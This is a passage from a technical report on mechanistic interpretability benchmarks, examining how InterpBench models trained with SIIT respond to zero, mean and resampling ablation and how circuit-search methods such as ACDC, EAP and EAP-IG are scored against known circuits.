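The original strictness loss has a further weakness, because it swaps only one unaligned node at a time. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe how a model might keep using unaligned nodes despite this loss. Suppose two heads outside the circuit both do the same work as the head in the circuit. Whenever training swaps one, the other still carries information about the base input, and a later MLP could compare their outputs and ignore the one that looked out of place. Each head would then seem to have no effect, although together they contribute to the answer. This would be a form of backup behaviour, like that of the backup heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Anders and Garriga-Alonso offer the idea as speculation and don't report observing it in a model.

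Their remedy is to include each unaligned node in the swap with probability one half, and to swap all the included nodes together, using the same donor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = w_{\text{strict}}\ \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, U)\big)$$

where *U* is the random set. Every subset of the unaligned nodes is equally likely, so the two heads can no longer rely on one of them being intact. The three-node example shows why swapping everything every time wouldn't be enough, since B and C cancel when they move together. Random subsets separate them half the time.

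The number of subsets doubles with each extra node, so nine unaligned nodes have 512 subsets. A typical draw swaps four or five of the nodes. Swapping all nine together is the case closest to an ordinary faithfulness test, but it happens only about once in 512 draws during training.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also replaced the three weight updates per batch with one update on the sum of the losses. They were uneasy that the original method worked better with three updates, because each update was then minimising a different function. They traced the difference to Adam, the standard optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Lowering the decay rate of one of these averages from 0.999 to 0.9, so that older gradients counted for less, made training on the summed loss converge. They also gradually lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002.

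Gupta and colleagues used this later variant to train the models they added to InterpBench after their main evaluation. They trained the 16 main models with the original algorithm, which does not directly protect against backup behaviour.

### What InterpBench contains

The first version of InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, had 17 models. By the October 2025 version it had 86:

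| Source of the circuit | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr programs written with GPT-4, used in the main evaluation | 16 | Original SIIT |
| More Tracr programs written with GPT-4 | 10 | Later variant |
| Programs from TracrBench | 59 | Later variant |
| A simplified IOI circuit | 1 | Original SIIT, with adjusted losses |

The task of removing consecutive duplicate tokens appears in both the main 16 and the additional 10, so the number of distinct tasks may be one less than the total.

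For each of the main Tracr tasks, Gupta and colleagues drew 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs and used the compiled model's outputs as the correct answers. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The models are tiny, as shown by the metadata iarcuschin posted in *Add new models*, an update to the benchmark's online repository. The weight counts below include heads and MLPs but not embeddings.

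| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Width of residual stream | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double each element | 2 | 4 | 4 | 384 |
| Swap neighbouring elements | 3 | 4 | 20 | 14,400 |
| X-Proportion on longer inputs | 2 | 4 | 120 | 345,600 |
| IOI | 6 | 4 | 64 | 2,457,600 |

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that the models in the first three rows, like the other Tracr-based ones, have no normalisation layers. The IOI model has them.

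The models are less varied than one would expect from their number. About two-thirds of the TracrBench tasks apply a function to each element separately, such as a square root or a test for primes, and so need no information from other positions. In the update that iarcuschin posted, seven of the ten new models come with identical files listing the edges in their circuits. These seven models, whose tasks include rounding, absolute values and sines, seem to share one circuit and differ only in the function it computes.

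SIIT also enforces the edge labels only partly and indirectly, because it swaps whole heads and MLPs, never single edges. Suppose the compiled model sends information from A to B and from B to C, with no direct edge from A to C. If the trained model learned a shortcut from A to C, then swapping B would leave C responding to A's original value, and the output could disagree with the compiled model's, which the IIT loss would penalise. There is no such constraint within a head. Gupta and colleagues say that a trained head may solve its part of the task through the positions it attends to, the information it copies, or both, so they don't distinguish a head's query, key and value inputs when they score search methods against the edge labels.

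The IOI model shows that SIIT also works with a circuit that wasn't compiled from a program. Its high-level model has three steps. The first finds the position of a repeated name, the second passes on which name to suppress, and the third raises the score of every other name. This leaves out most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including the backup heads. Gupta and colleagues align each step with an entire layer of the transformer, so the training doesn't determine which of the layer's heads carries out the step. They apply the IIT and strictness losses only to the final token, and train the model to predict the other tokens in the usual way.

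Most of the added models fall slightly short of the 100% that Gupta and colleagues required of the main 16. Only nine of the 69 reach 100% on both IIA and SIIA to three decimal places, but none of the 69 scores below 99.6% on either measure. The settings in iarcuschin's update stop training early once accuracy reaches 99.9%.

SIIT doesn't work on every program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* used it to try to train models on more TracrBench programs, largely without success. InterpBench covers just under half of TracrBench, and it probably leans towards programs that are easy to train with SIIT.

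### Checking one node at a time

To find out whether the strictness loss makes a difference, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models on the 16 main tasks with the strictness weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. They then resampled each node of each model on its own and measured how often the output changed. For a node *V* and one pair of inputs, the effect is

$$\text{effect}_V(b, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, V) \neq y_b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

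and the node's score is the average over many pairs of test inputs. On the two tasks with numerical outputs, only a difference of at least 0.05 counts as a change.

In the plain IIT models, many nodes outside the circuit had large effects, as in the 3*x* + 2 example. In the SIIT models, these effects were at or near zero. The table covers the SIIT models with the least clear-cut scores, along with the IOI model. An effect of 1 means that swapping the node always changed the output.

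| Task | Effects of nodes in the circuit | Largest effect outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | All 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.13 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Classify tokens by frequency | All 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.001 |

On the other 12 main tasks, the effect of every node outside the circuit rounded to 0.00. In every model except the one that copies its input, the weakest node in the circuit had a larger effect than the strongest node outside it. The published quartiles for the copying model are consistent with a circuit of two nodes, where swapping one always changes the output and swapping the other never does. The label "in the circuit" comes from the compiled model, and a node can have this label even if resampling detects no effect.

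Swapping one unaligned node in X-Proportion changes the output 9% of the time, even though the model supposedly reached 100% SIIA. The original validation code may explain this discrepancy. According to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, it measured IIA on only one node per validation batch. If it measured SIIA the same way, it could have missed an unaligned node that occasionally affects the output.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on five classification tasks with a finer measure of how far a swap moves the model's whole output distribution away from the right answer. They scaled it so that 0 means no movement and 1 means the output is as wrong as the donor's output would be. SIIT again separated the circuit's nodes from the rest, but plain IIT did not.

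The same test gives a much less clear result on a model that wasn't trained to contain a chosen circuit. On 10,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, heads in the circuit found by hand had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for heads and MLPs outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it. These averages exclude the first-layer MLP, which changed the output 99.9% of the time when swapped. Wang and colleagues didn't study that MLP, so it isn't clear whether it belongs in the circuit.

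For the 16 main models, the check has the same limits as the training. It resamples one node at a time, so it can't detect backup behaviour among several unaligned nodes. It also can't detect a constant that the rest of the model depends on. Gupta and colleagues repeated the single-node test with other replacement values, and the separation remained with means but not with zeros.

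## Ablating everything outside a trained-in circuit

The usual faithfulness test replaces everything outside a circuit at once. Gupta and colleagues ran it on their 16 main InterpBench models, using both means and zeros as replacements, and most models fell short of full accuracy, even though their trained-in circuits should make them easy cases. In the model that reverses words, zeroing any single node outside the circuit had no measurable effect on the answers, but zeroing all those nodes together made 45% of the answers wrong.

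### Replacing one node at a time

Replacing a single outside node's activation with its mean had much the same effect as resampling it. The largest effect was 0.09, in X-Proportion, where replacing one outside node changed 9% of the outputs. The next largest was 0.04, and no other model had an outside node above 0.01. Using means weakened the effects of nodes inside the circuit. In the spam-detection model, for example, resampling a circuit node always changed the output, but replacing it with its mean changed only 22% of outputs.

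The effects of zeroing nodes depend much more on the model. In eight of the 16 models, zeroing any one node outside the circuit still had no effect to three decimal places. In six others, the largest effect was between 0.01 and 0.11. The two models with numerical outputs had much larger effects. In X-Proportion, zeroing one outside node changed 43% of outputs. In the other, which subtracts the fraction of closing tokens so far from the fraction of opening tokens, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of outputs, and zeroing the one with the largest effect changed all of them.

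Gupta and colleagues point out that numerical tasks are easier to disturb, because a shift of 0.05 is enough to count as a change, whereas a classification changes only if a different answer scores higher than the original.

Zeroing nodes also makes it harder to distinguish the circuit from the rest of the model. In four models, the most influential outside node had a larger effect than the least influential circuit node. In the oddest case, spam detection, zeroing a circuit node never changed the output, but zeroing one outside node changed 10% of outputs.

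### Replacing the whole complement

Gupta and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit at once. The table shows the effect of this and the largest effect of zeroing any one of those nodes.

| Task | Largest effect of zeroing one outside node | Accuracy with complement at means | Accuracy with complement at zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify tokens by emoji sentiment | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
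| Detect spam keywords | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Count words by length | 0.113 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| Identify the trend in numbers | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.943 |
| Classify tokens by frequency | 0.112 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
| Alternate capital letters | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.989 |
| Odd or even token length | 0.000 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.107 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| Reverse words, with exceptions | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.548 |
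| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.067 | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| Ratio of vowels to consonants | 0.000 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
| Abbreviate tokens | 0.000 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| Repeat tokens in a cascade | 0.013 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Opening minus closing tokens | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| X-Proportion | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.131 |

Accuracy averages about 0.79 with mean ablation and 0.72 with zero ablation, or 0.86 and 0.80 without the two numerical tasks. Mean ablation gives higher accuracy in ten models and zero ablation in four, and they tie in two.

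The effect of the ablation method varies by model, which the averages don't show. The emoji classifier has perfect accuracy with either zero or mean ablation, as a model with a known circuit should. Zero ablation reduces accuracy far more than mean ablation in the word-reversal model, but mean ablation reduces it more in the abbreviation model. In ten of the models, the choice of method changes accuracy by less than 0.1.

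The effect of zeroing one outside node poorly predicts the effect of zeroing all of them. In the eight models where zeroing one outside node did nothing, accuracy after zeroing all of them ranged from 0.548 to 1.

A high score isn't always good evidence for the circuit, either. The spam detector keeps 99.5% accuracy when everything outside the circuit is zeroed, but it also keeps all of its accuracy when a circuit node is zeroed, so the test doesn't show which part of the model is responsible for the result. In the word-reversal model, zeroing a circuit node changes 54% of outputs and zeroing everything outside the circuit changes 45%, so by this measure the rest of the model matters almost as much as a circuit node. With mean ablation, the figures are 76% and 16%, which is closer to what the trainers intended.

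Middling scores such as 0.641 are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. The InterpBench table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much worse a random set of nodes would do.

### How close counts as correct

X-Proportion's score of zero with means looks like a complete failure, but it depends heavily on the tolerance of 0.05. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement with looser tolerances:

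| Tolerance | Share of outputs counted as correct |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

So the ablated model is usually off by between 0.1 and 0.5. That makes the original zero less alarming, but the higher figures aren't reassuring, because the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, and a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

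Even a tolerance of 0.25 is generous. Suppose the inputs are four letters long, with x, a, b and c equally likely at each position. A model that ignored the input and always answered roughly a quarter would then score 72% or 87%, depending on whether an error of exactly 0.25 counts as correct. These figures are an illustrative calculation, not a published baseline. The ablated model's 84.1% is therefore weak evidence that the circuit still computes the proportion. Measuring how well the ablated outputs track the correct ones across inputs would be more informative.

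### Constants that zeroing removes

Zeroing the nodes outside the circuit removes their constant contributions, which the strictness loss doesn't penalize. Single-node tests can miss the resulting damage. In an invented example, a model answers yes if the sum of its nodes' outputs is positive, and no otherwise. The circuit is one node, which outputs 3 when the answer should be yes and 1 when it should be no. Three outside nodes each output −0.7 on every input. Zeroing all three makes the model answer yes every time, but single-node tests miss this because zeroing any one of them changes no answers.

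| Outside nodes set to zero | Sum when the answer should be yes | Sum when it should be no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | −1.1 | Both right |
| One | 1.6 | −0.4 | Both right |
| Two | 2.3 | 0.3 | Always answers yes |
| All three | 3.0 | 1.0 | Always answers yes |

These three nodes always have the value −0.7, so averaging or resampling them, one at a time or together, has no effect. The model would satisfy the strictness loss but still fail on every "no" input if all three were zeroed.

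Errors from zeroing different nodes can also cancel out. In a post on the circuit metrics that Wang and colleagues used for IOI, Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1. Zeroing only one of those two makes the output wrong, but zeroing both leaves it correct. Something similar seems to happen in the opening-minus-closing model. Zeroing one of its outside nodes changes every output, yet zeroing all of them leaves 25% of outputs correct, so on those inputs zeroing the other nodes must cancel the first node's effect.

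The model that copies its input gives direct evidence of a constant, though that constant is inside the circuit. At least one circuit node can be resampled or replaced by its average with no effect, but zeroing any node in that circuit changes 35% of outputs. The model's output therefore depends on something that node supplies, which doesn't vary with the input in any way that affects the answer.

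The evidence for outside nodes is less direct. Gupta and colleagues measured the size and variation of each node's output. They report that most outside nodes with a large effect when set to zero have small outputs that vary little, which fits the idea that they act as constants. But the output of their example, a head in the last layer of X-Proportion, has an average size of 1.51 and a spread of 0.55, which is a lot of variation for a constant. They also say they don't understand the role of one MLP in the word-counting model.

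### Small changes and unusual combinations

Constant outputs from nodes outside the circuit don't explain why accuracy falls under mean ablation. If a node wrote the same vector on every input, its mean would be that vector, and replacing its output with the mean would change nothing. This assumes a separate mean for each position. Gupta and colleagues describe the replacement only as the node's mean over the dataset, so pooling across positions may account for some of the loss.

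Otherwise, outside nodes must vary with the input. Single-node tests can miss this because they count only changed answers. An outside node might slightly raise the right answer's score on some inputs and lower it on others without changing which answer scores highest. Several such nodes together could change the answer when the top scores are close. SIIT discourages this but doesn't rule it out, since training of the 16 main models stopped once single swaps no longer changed any answers on the validation data.

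Replacing many nodes can also put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs, even if each replacement is an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer's normal states fill a disc of radius *r*. Take a state at the far right of the disc and another at the very top, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the one with the vertical coordinate of the other. Both coordinates are within their normal ranges, but the new point is at a distance of

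$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

from the centre, which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce states like this for almost any shape, the exception being a box lined up with the axes. Ablating a complement has the same problem on a larger scale, because the circuit's activations reflect the current prompt and the replacements around them don't.

Grant and colleagues call an unusual state harmless if its difference from normal states doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on normal inputs. A pernicious state can produce the expected answer, in which case the test overestimates how well the circuit works.

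Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways of this kind into four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to a model with 7 billion parameters. In the version that was hardest to detect, a pathway acted through 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual. To try to identify interventions that had succeeded through the pathway, they forced every later neuron back into its normal range and measured how much the result changed. In the three larger models, this gave AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. So checking replacement values one at a time doesn't show that the combined state is normal.

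These pathways were planted deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real models have them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons with activations outside their normal ranges. That check would miss pathways that depend only on unusual combinations of activations that are each within their normal range.

Neither mechanism obviously explains why some models do better with zeros than with means. Some nodes outside the circuit may output close to zero on most inputs and large values on a few. Zero would then be close to their usual output, while the mean would be a value they rarely take. The published tables can't confirm this.

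### Is zero ablation unreliable, or is the circuit incomplete?

Gupta and colleagues mention two possible explanations for their zero-ablation results. The trained-in circuits may not be entirely true, or zero ablation may be unreliable, as is commonly believed. For the second explanation they cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), but that paper reports only tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a model's activations cause abnormal behaviour. It suggests that this may make claims about the model unreliable and calls for further study.

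These explanations aren't really alternatives, because a replacement, however strange, can have an effect only if the circuit or the output responds to the outside nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation in this way, arguing that an abnormal state matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes. Compiled Tracr models have no such dependence because their idle heads and MLPs do nothing. In most InterpBench models, something downstream does respond to the outside nodes, as every accuracy below 1 in the table shows. It remains unclear whether that response plays any part in how the model normally gets its answers.

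The Tracr-based InterpBench models have no normalisation layers, so if an outside node wrote exactly the same vector at every position on every input, we could add that vector's effect to the biases of later components and delete the node. The model's outputs would stay the same, and zeroing the node would no longer matter. If the planted circuit fails only when outside nodes are set to zero, the failure is therefore weak evidence against it, although the constants would still be needed to rebuild the model, as with the positional edge in X-Proportion.

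A performance loss under mean ablation is stronger evidence that the circuit is incomplete, because biases can't absorb a contribution that changes with the input. It isn't conclusive, since the circuit might tolerate normal variation in the outside nodes and fail only on combinations of values that never normally occur. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that abnormal states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so a low score under mean ablation would underestimate the circuit. This is plausible, but the planted pathways show that mean ablation can also overestimate it.

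Optimal ablation could help separate the explanations. It replaces an activation with a constant learned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. If such constants in the complement restored full accuracy, the nodes outside the circuit could not be carrying input information that the task needs, and the losses with means would come from the inserted values. When Li and Janson ablated single components of GPT-2 small on IOI, they found that the inserted values caused most of the loss. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33% of the loss with the mean and 11% of the loss with zeros. Gupta and colleagues did not test optimal ablation.

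They don't report resampling everything outside the circuit at once in the 16 main models either, although this is the joint test closest to how those models were trained. Geng and colleagues did run this test on ten later InterpBench models, and the circuits agreed with the full models on 97% to 100% of answers. However, those ten models had been trained with joint swaps of outside nodes, so the results are weak evidence about models trained with one swap at a time.

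### What the training certifies

A network is most robust to the kinds of disruption it was trained with. *The Hydra Effect* says that zero ablation usually pushes activations outside their normal range unless the network was trained with something like layer dropout, which randomly skips whole layers. SIIT similarly exposes a network to donor values during training, but not to zeros.

The evidence that an InterpBench circuit is correct covers only the kinds of interventions used in training. For the 16 main models, these are single-node swaps with donor values from inputs like those in the training data. For the 69 models added later, they also include joint swaps of outside nodes. The evidence doesn't cover replacing nodes with means or zeros. The single-node results with means show that a model can behave well under interventions it wasn't trained on, but the joint results show that it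 doesn't do so reliably.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso make this point more generally, saying that a description of a network may be good under one test and bad under another. A trained network has a single mechanism, because its weights are fixed, but SIIT doesn't reveal that mechanism. The circuit labels record which nodes the trainers wanted the model to use, and the swaps test whether the model uses them as intended. Neither shows that the other nodes are idle.

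The mismatch that affected scores on the Tracr models can therefore occur here too. In the opening-minus-closing model, a search method based on zero ablation would select several outside nodes that do change the output, and the benchmark would count them as mistakes.

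## Scoring how well search methods recover the true edges

Most search methods decide which edges matter by estimating what would happen if an edge carried a different signal. Each of these methods therefore has a built-in ablation policy, and its AUROC on a model with a known circuit depends on both the search and the policy. Gupta and colleagues compared five such methods on their 16 main InterpBench models.

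### Where the replacement enters

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries replacing the signal on one incoming edge at a time. Conmy and colleagues measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. ACDC removes the edge if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, F_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, F) < \tau$$

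where *M* is the full model, *F* is the model with every edge removed so far ablated, *F*_new has one more edge ablated, and τ is a threshold. Removed edges keep carrying donor activations for the rest of the search, so ACDC tests each edge in a model that is already partly ablated. If two edges carry the same information, removing one does little harm, but the other then becomes essential and survives. Which one survives depends on the order of the search. ACDC is also slow. One run on the IOI task took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

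Subnetwork probing considers all the nodes at once. It gives each node *u* a mask *m* between 0 and 1, and the node sends out

$$m_u z_u + (1 - m_u)\, z'_u$$

where *z* is its normal activation and *z′* is the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Researchers originally used the method to look for linguistic information in a model's hidden states, and its masks shrank activations towards zero. Conmy and colleagues changed it to blend in donor activations instead. Edge subnetwork probing works the same way but has a mask for every edge.

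Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't carry out the replacements at all. It estimates their effects from gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v \mathcal{L}$$

Here ∇_v *L* is the gradient of the loss, or another performance measure, with respect to the input of node *v* in the normal run. The ablation policy determines *z′*, which can be a donor activation, an average or zero. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt to score every edge.

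The toy model from the start of the report shows how much *z′* matters. C outputs A + B − 3, or zero if that is negative. On the test prompt, A is 2 and B is 4, so C outputs 3. Let *L* be C's output, and suppose A averages 0 over the donors and B averages 3. The gradient at C's input is 1, so each EAP score is *z′* − *z*.

| Replacement | Edge | EAP score | Actual change in C's output |
|---|---|---|---|
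| Zero | A → C | −2 | −2 |
| Zero | B → C | −4 | −3 |
| Mean | A → C | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | B → C | −1 | −1 |

When the edges are ranked by size, B → C comes first if activations are replaced with zeros, and A → C comes first if they are replaced with means. If the known circuit runs through A, the same search on the same prompt gets the order right only with mean replacement.

With zeros, EAP also overestimates the effect of B → C, because C's output stops falling once B's output drops below 1, while EAP assumes the gradient stays at 1. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed for finding circuits, corrects for this by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and replaced states. For B → C, the gradient is 1 over three-quarters of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score becomes −4 × ¾ = −3, which matches the true effect. Variants of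 EAP-IG interpolate between inputs, activations or edge masks. In all of them, the replacement affects both the difference term and the path along which the method measures gradients.

### Turning scores into an AUROC

EAP and EAP-IG score every edge, so a single run produces a whole ROC curve. ACDC and subnetwork probing produce one circuit per run, so they have to be run repeatedly with different thresholds or penalties, and each run adds one point to the curve.

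All five methods treat a head's query, key and value inputs separately, but SIIT trains whole heads. Before scoring, Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as part of a circuit if any of its three inputs is. They do this for both the proposed circuit and the known one, so a search isn't penalized for finding a head's query input when the head really uses its value input.

Promotion can also create errors. Suppose a method wrongly picks each of an irrelevant head's three inputs 5% of the time, independently. Promotion then wrongly includes the head 14% of the time, because one wrong input is enough. Likewise, if the method finds each input of a head in the circuit 50% of the time, promotion finds the head 88% of the time. Promotion can raise both the true-positive and false-positive rates, and its net effect on AUROC depends on how a method's mistakes cluster.

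Node subnetwork probing never scores edges, so Gupta and colleagues instead include an edge if the method keeps the nodes at both ends. As on the Tracr models, unneeded edges between correctly chosen nodes therefore count as errors.

The choice of points on the ROC curve can change which method scores highest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran all five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when the researchers drew each curve from circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. Neither choice treats the methods quite equally. Many InterpBench models have only 110 possible edges, so 0.1% of them is less than one edge. With all thresholds, EAP and EAP-IG get a point for every distinct score, while ACDC and subnetwork probing get at most 16, plus the two ends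 of the curve.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still recover the circuit poorly. In the same rerun, the median known circuit contained only 5.7% of the model's edges. The researchers' own method, a graph neural network trained on known circuits, had a median AUROC of 0.946. But when they limited it to circuits no larger than the known ones, about half the edges it chose were wrong (median precision 0.534), and it missed about half the true ones (median recall 0.462). ACDC and EAP had higher precision and recall despite slightly lower AUROCs.

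Promotion also reduces the variety of the benchmark. Once the query, key and value inputs are merged, 48 of the InterpBench models have the same circuit as one of eight others. A method's average over the full collection would therefore count its performance on a few circuits many times.

### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the differences in AUROC were statistically significant and also reported an effect size, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

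| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

On the larger set of known circuits, ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node subnetwork probing. Conmy and colleagues had found no clear winner between ACDC and subnetwork probing on a handful of tasks. But much of ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing seems to come from scoring nodes rather than edges in the latter. When subnetwork probing masks edges directly, the effect size falls from 0.742 to 0.541, which is close to no difference.

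This small difference is significant while the slightly larger one with EAP-IG isn't, probably because the published p-values come from a different test from the one Gupta and colleagues name. They name the Mann–Whitney U-test, which ignores the fact that both methods ran on the same models. On that test, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7. Several of the published values are instead exact multiples of 1/65,536, as expected from a signed-rank test on 16 pairs, and that test suits this design better. If the p-values do come from that test, ACDC beat edge subnetwork probing by small margins but fairly consistently, and edge subnetwork probing beat plain EAP on all 16 models.

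A test on 16 models didn't detect a difference between EAP-IG and ACDC (p = 0.10). This doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. ACDC also failed, for unexplained reasons, on the model that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, where every method except plain EAP beat it.

The methods differed in their loss functions as well as in how they searched. ACDC and both kinds of subnetwork probing used KL divergence for classification tasks and squared distance for numerical ones, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy and absolute error. Gupta and colleagues don't say which replacement values each search used. The comparison therefore ranks five complete procedures, and changing the loss or the replacement values might change the ranking.

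### Do small gradients explain the failures?

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models. They suggest this could explain the weak results of EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients, whereas ACDC measures effects directly. The gradients may be small because training continued until the models reached 100% on both intervention measures. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.999 has almost no loss, so the gradient is tiny even at an edge whose removal would change the answer. EAP-IG does well, perhaps because it also takes gradients at points closer to the replaced state, where the model is less certain.

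This explanation is plausible but incomplete. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every gradient by a thousand would leave it unchanged. Small gradients can lower AUROC only if they shrink some edges' scores more than others. This could happen through averaging, because prompts on which the model is slightly less certain have larger gradients and could dominate an edge's average score. It could also happen through saturation inside the model, because an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position has almost no gradient through its query and key inputs but can still have a large one through its value input. Gupta and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

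Gradients alone also don't easily explain the later rerun. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, plain EAP had a median AUROC only slightly below 0.946, although SIIT had trained these models to similar standards. The two studies used different sets of models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The studies also turned scores into circuits differently. For each method, the rerun used validation data to choose whether to rank edges by their raw scores or by the absolute values. That choice can matter a lot for EAP, because replacing one edge may raise the loss while replacing another lowers it. Some of plain EAP's poor results in 2024 may therefore be due to the models or to how its scores were handled.

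### Missed edges

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 16 models to test CircuitLasso, a search method that ablates nothing. CircuitLasso records activations on ordinary runs and uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty sets weak coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges. The method needs no backward passes. Averaged across the models, including the IOI model, it took 16 seconds per model, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP.

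Yin and colleagues scored one circuit per method by counting its missed and spurious edges. The table gives averages over the 16 models. Its last row follows from the sizes of the known circuits, which have between two and eight edges, and isn't a published baseline.

| Method | Missed edges | Spurious edges | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
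| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Proposing no edges | 3.31 | 0 | 100% |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that the two are statistically equivalent. None of the methods did very well. EAP made an average of 3.08 errors per model, barely fewer than the 3.31 one would make by proposing no edges. Even EAP-IG found only about half of the true edges on average.

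Nine of the models have only two true edges. In each of them, EAP-IG found exactly one true edge and added no spurious ones. This regularity suggests a systematic cause, perhaps the cut-off. A looser cut-off would include more true edges but also more false ones, so the shares in the table describe the chosen circuits, not the full rankings that AUROC measures. Whether spurious or missing edges are the more serious fault depends on how the circuit will be used. Yin and colleagues consider spurious edges worse, but if the two true edges form the only path from input to output, a circuit missing either one can't do the task.

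On the model that identifies trends in numbers, all three methods missed every true edge and proposed two false ones. The similarity between the regression and gradient failures is surprising. The trained model may send information along edges other than the labelled ones, as SIIT discourages this only indirectly, but the published results don't show whether it does.

CircuitLasso uses no replacement value, but its results still depend on the choice of prompts. Yin and colleagues fit the regression to the same normal and corrupted prompts they use for EAP, and they average each activation over tokens. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt can't explain variation in a later component's activations, so the regression would probably miss many of the constant signals that resampling also misses.

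### Changing the ablation but not the search

None of these comparisons on InterpBench varies the ablation method while keeping the search method fixed. They can show that one complete procedure recovers more labelled edges than another, but not whether the improvement comes from its search or its ablation.

Conmy and colleagues varied the replacement on Tracr models and on language models with circuits found by hand. On the three language tasks (IOI, completing years and completing Python documentation), ACDC's AUROC was about 0.05 higher than node subnetwork probing's when both used resampling. When both used zeros, the lead was still about 0.05 on IOI but grew to 0.54 on years and 0.48 on documentation. The gap between two search methods can therefore depend heavily on which replacement both use, although hand-found circuits can't be used to tell which replacement is better.

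Their scores for HISP, which ranks nodes by a product like EAP's, are harder to use. HISP's formula changes with the replacement, but its edge AUROCs with resampling and zeros agree to three decimal places on every task except IOI, where they differ by 0.003 or less. This is unexpected and may mean that both sets of runs used the same replacement.

A more informative experiment would run each of the five methods with donor, mean and zero ablation on the same InterpBench models, using the same loss and scoring rules. Donor ablation, or resampling, would still have an advantage, because SIIT used resampling to train and check the circuits that provide the edge labels.

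## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: faithfulness scores against true edges

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measure search methods by faithfulness on four pretrained language models, and by AUROC on a fifth, smaller model that they trained to contain a known circuit. They tried three replacements with one search method, EAP. Counterfactual replacements beat the other two by a wide margin in faithfulness on GPT-2 small, but came last in AUROC on the known circuit.

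### Tasks, models and fixed partners

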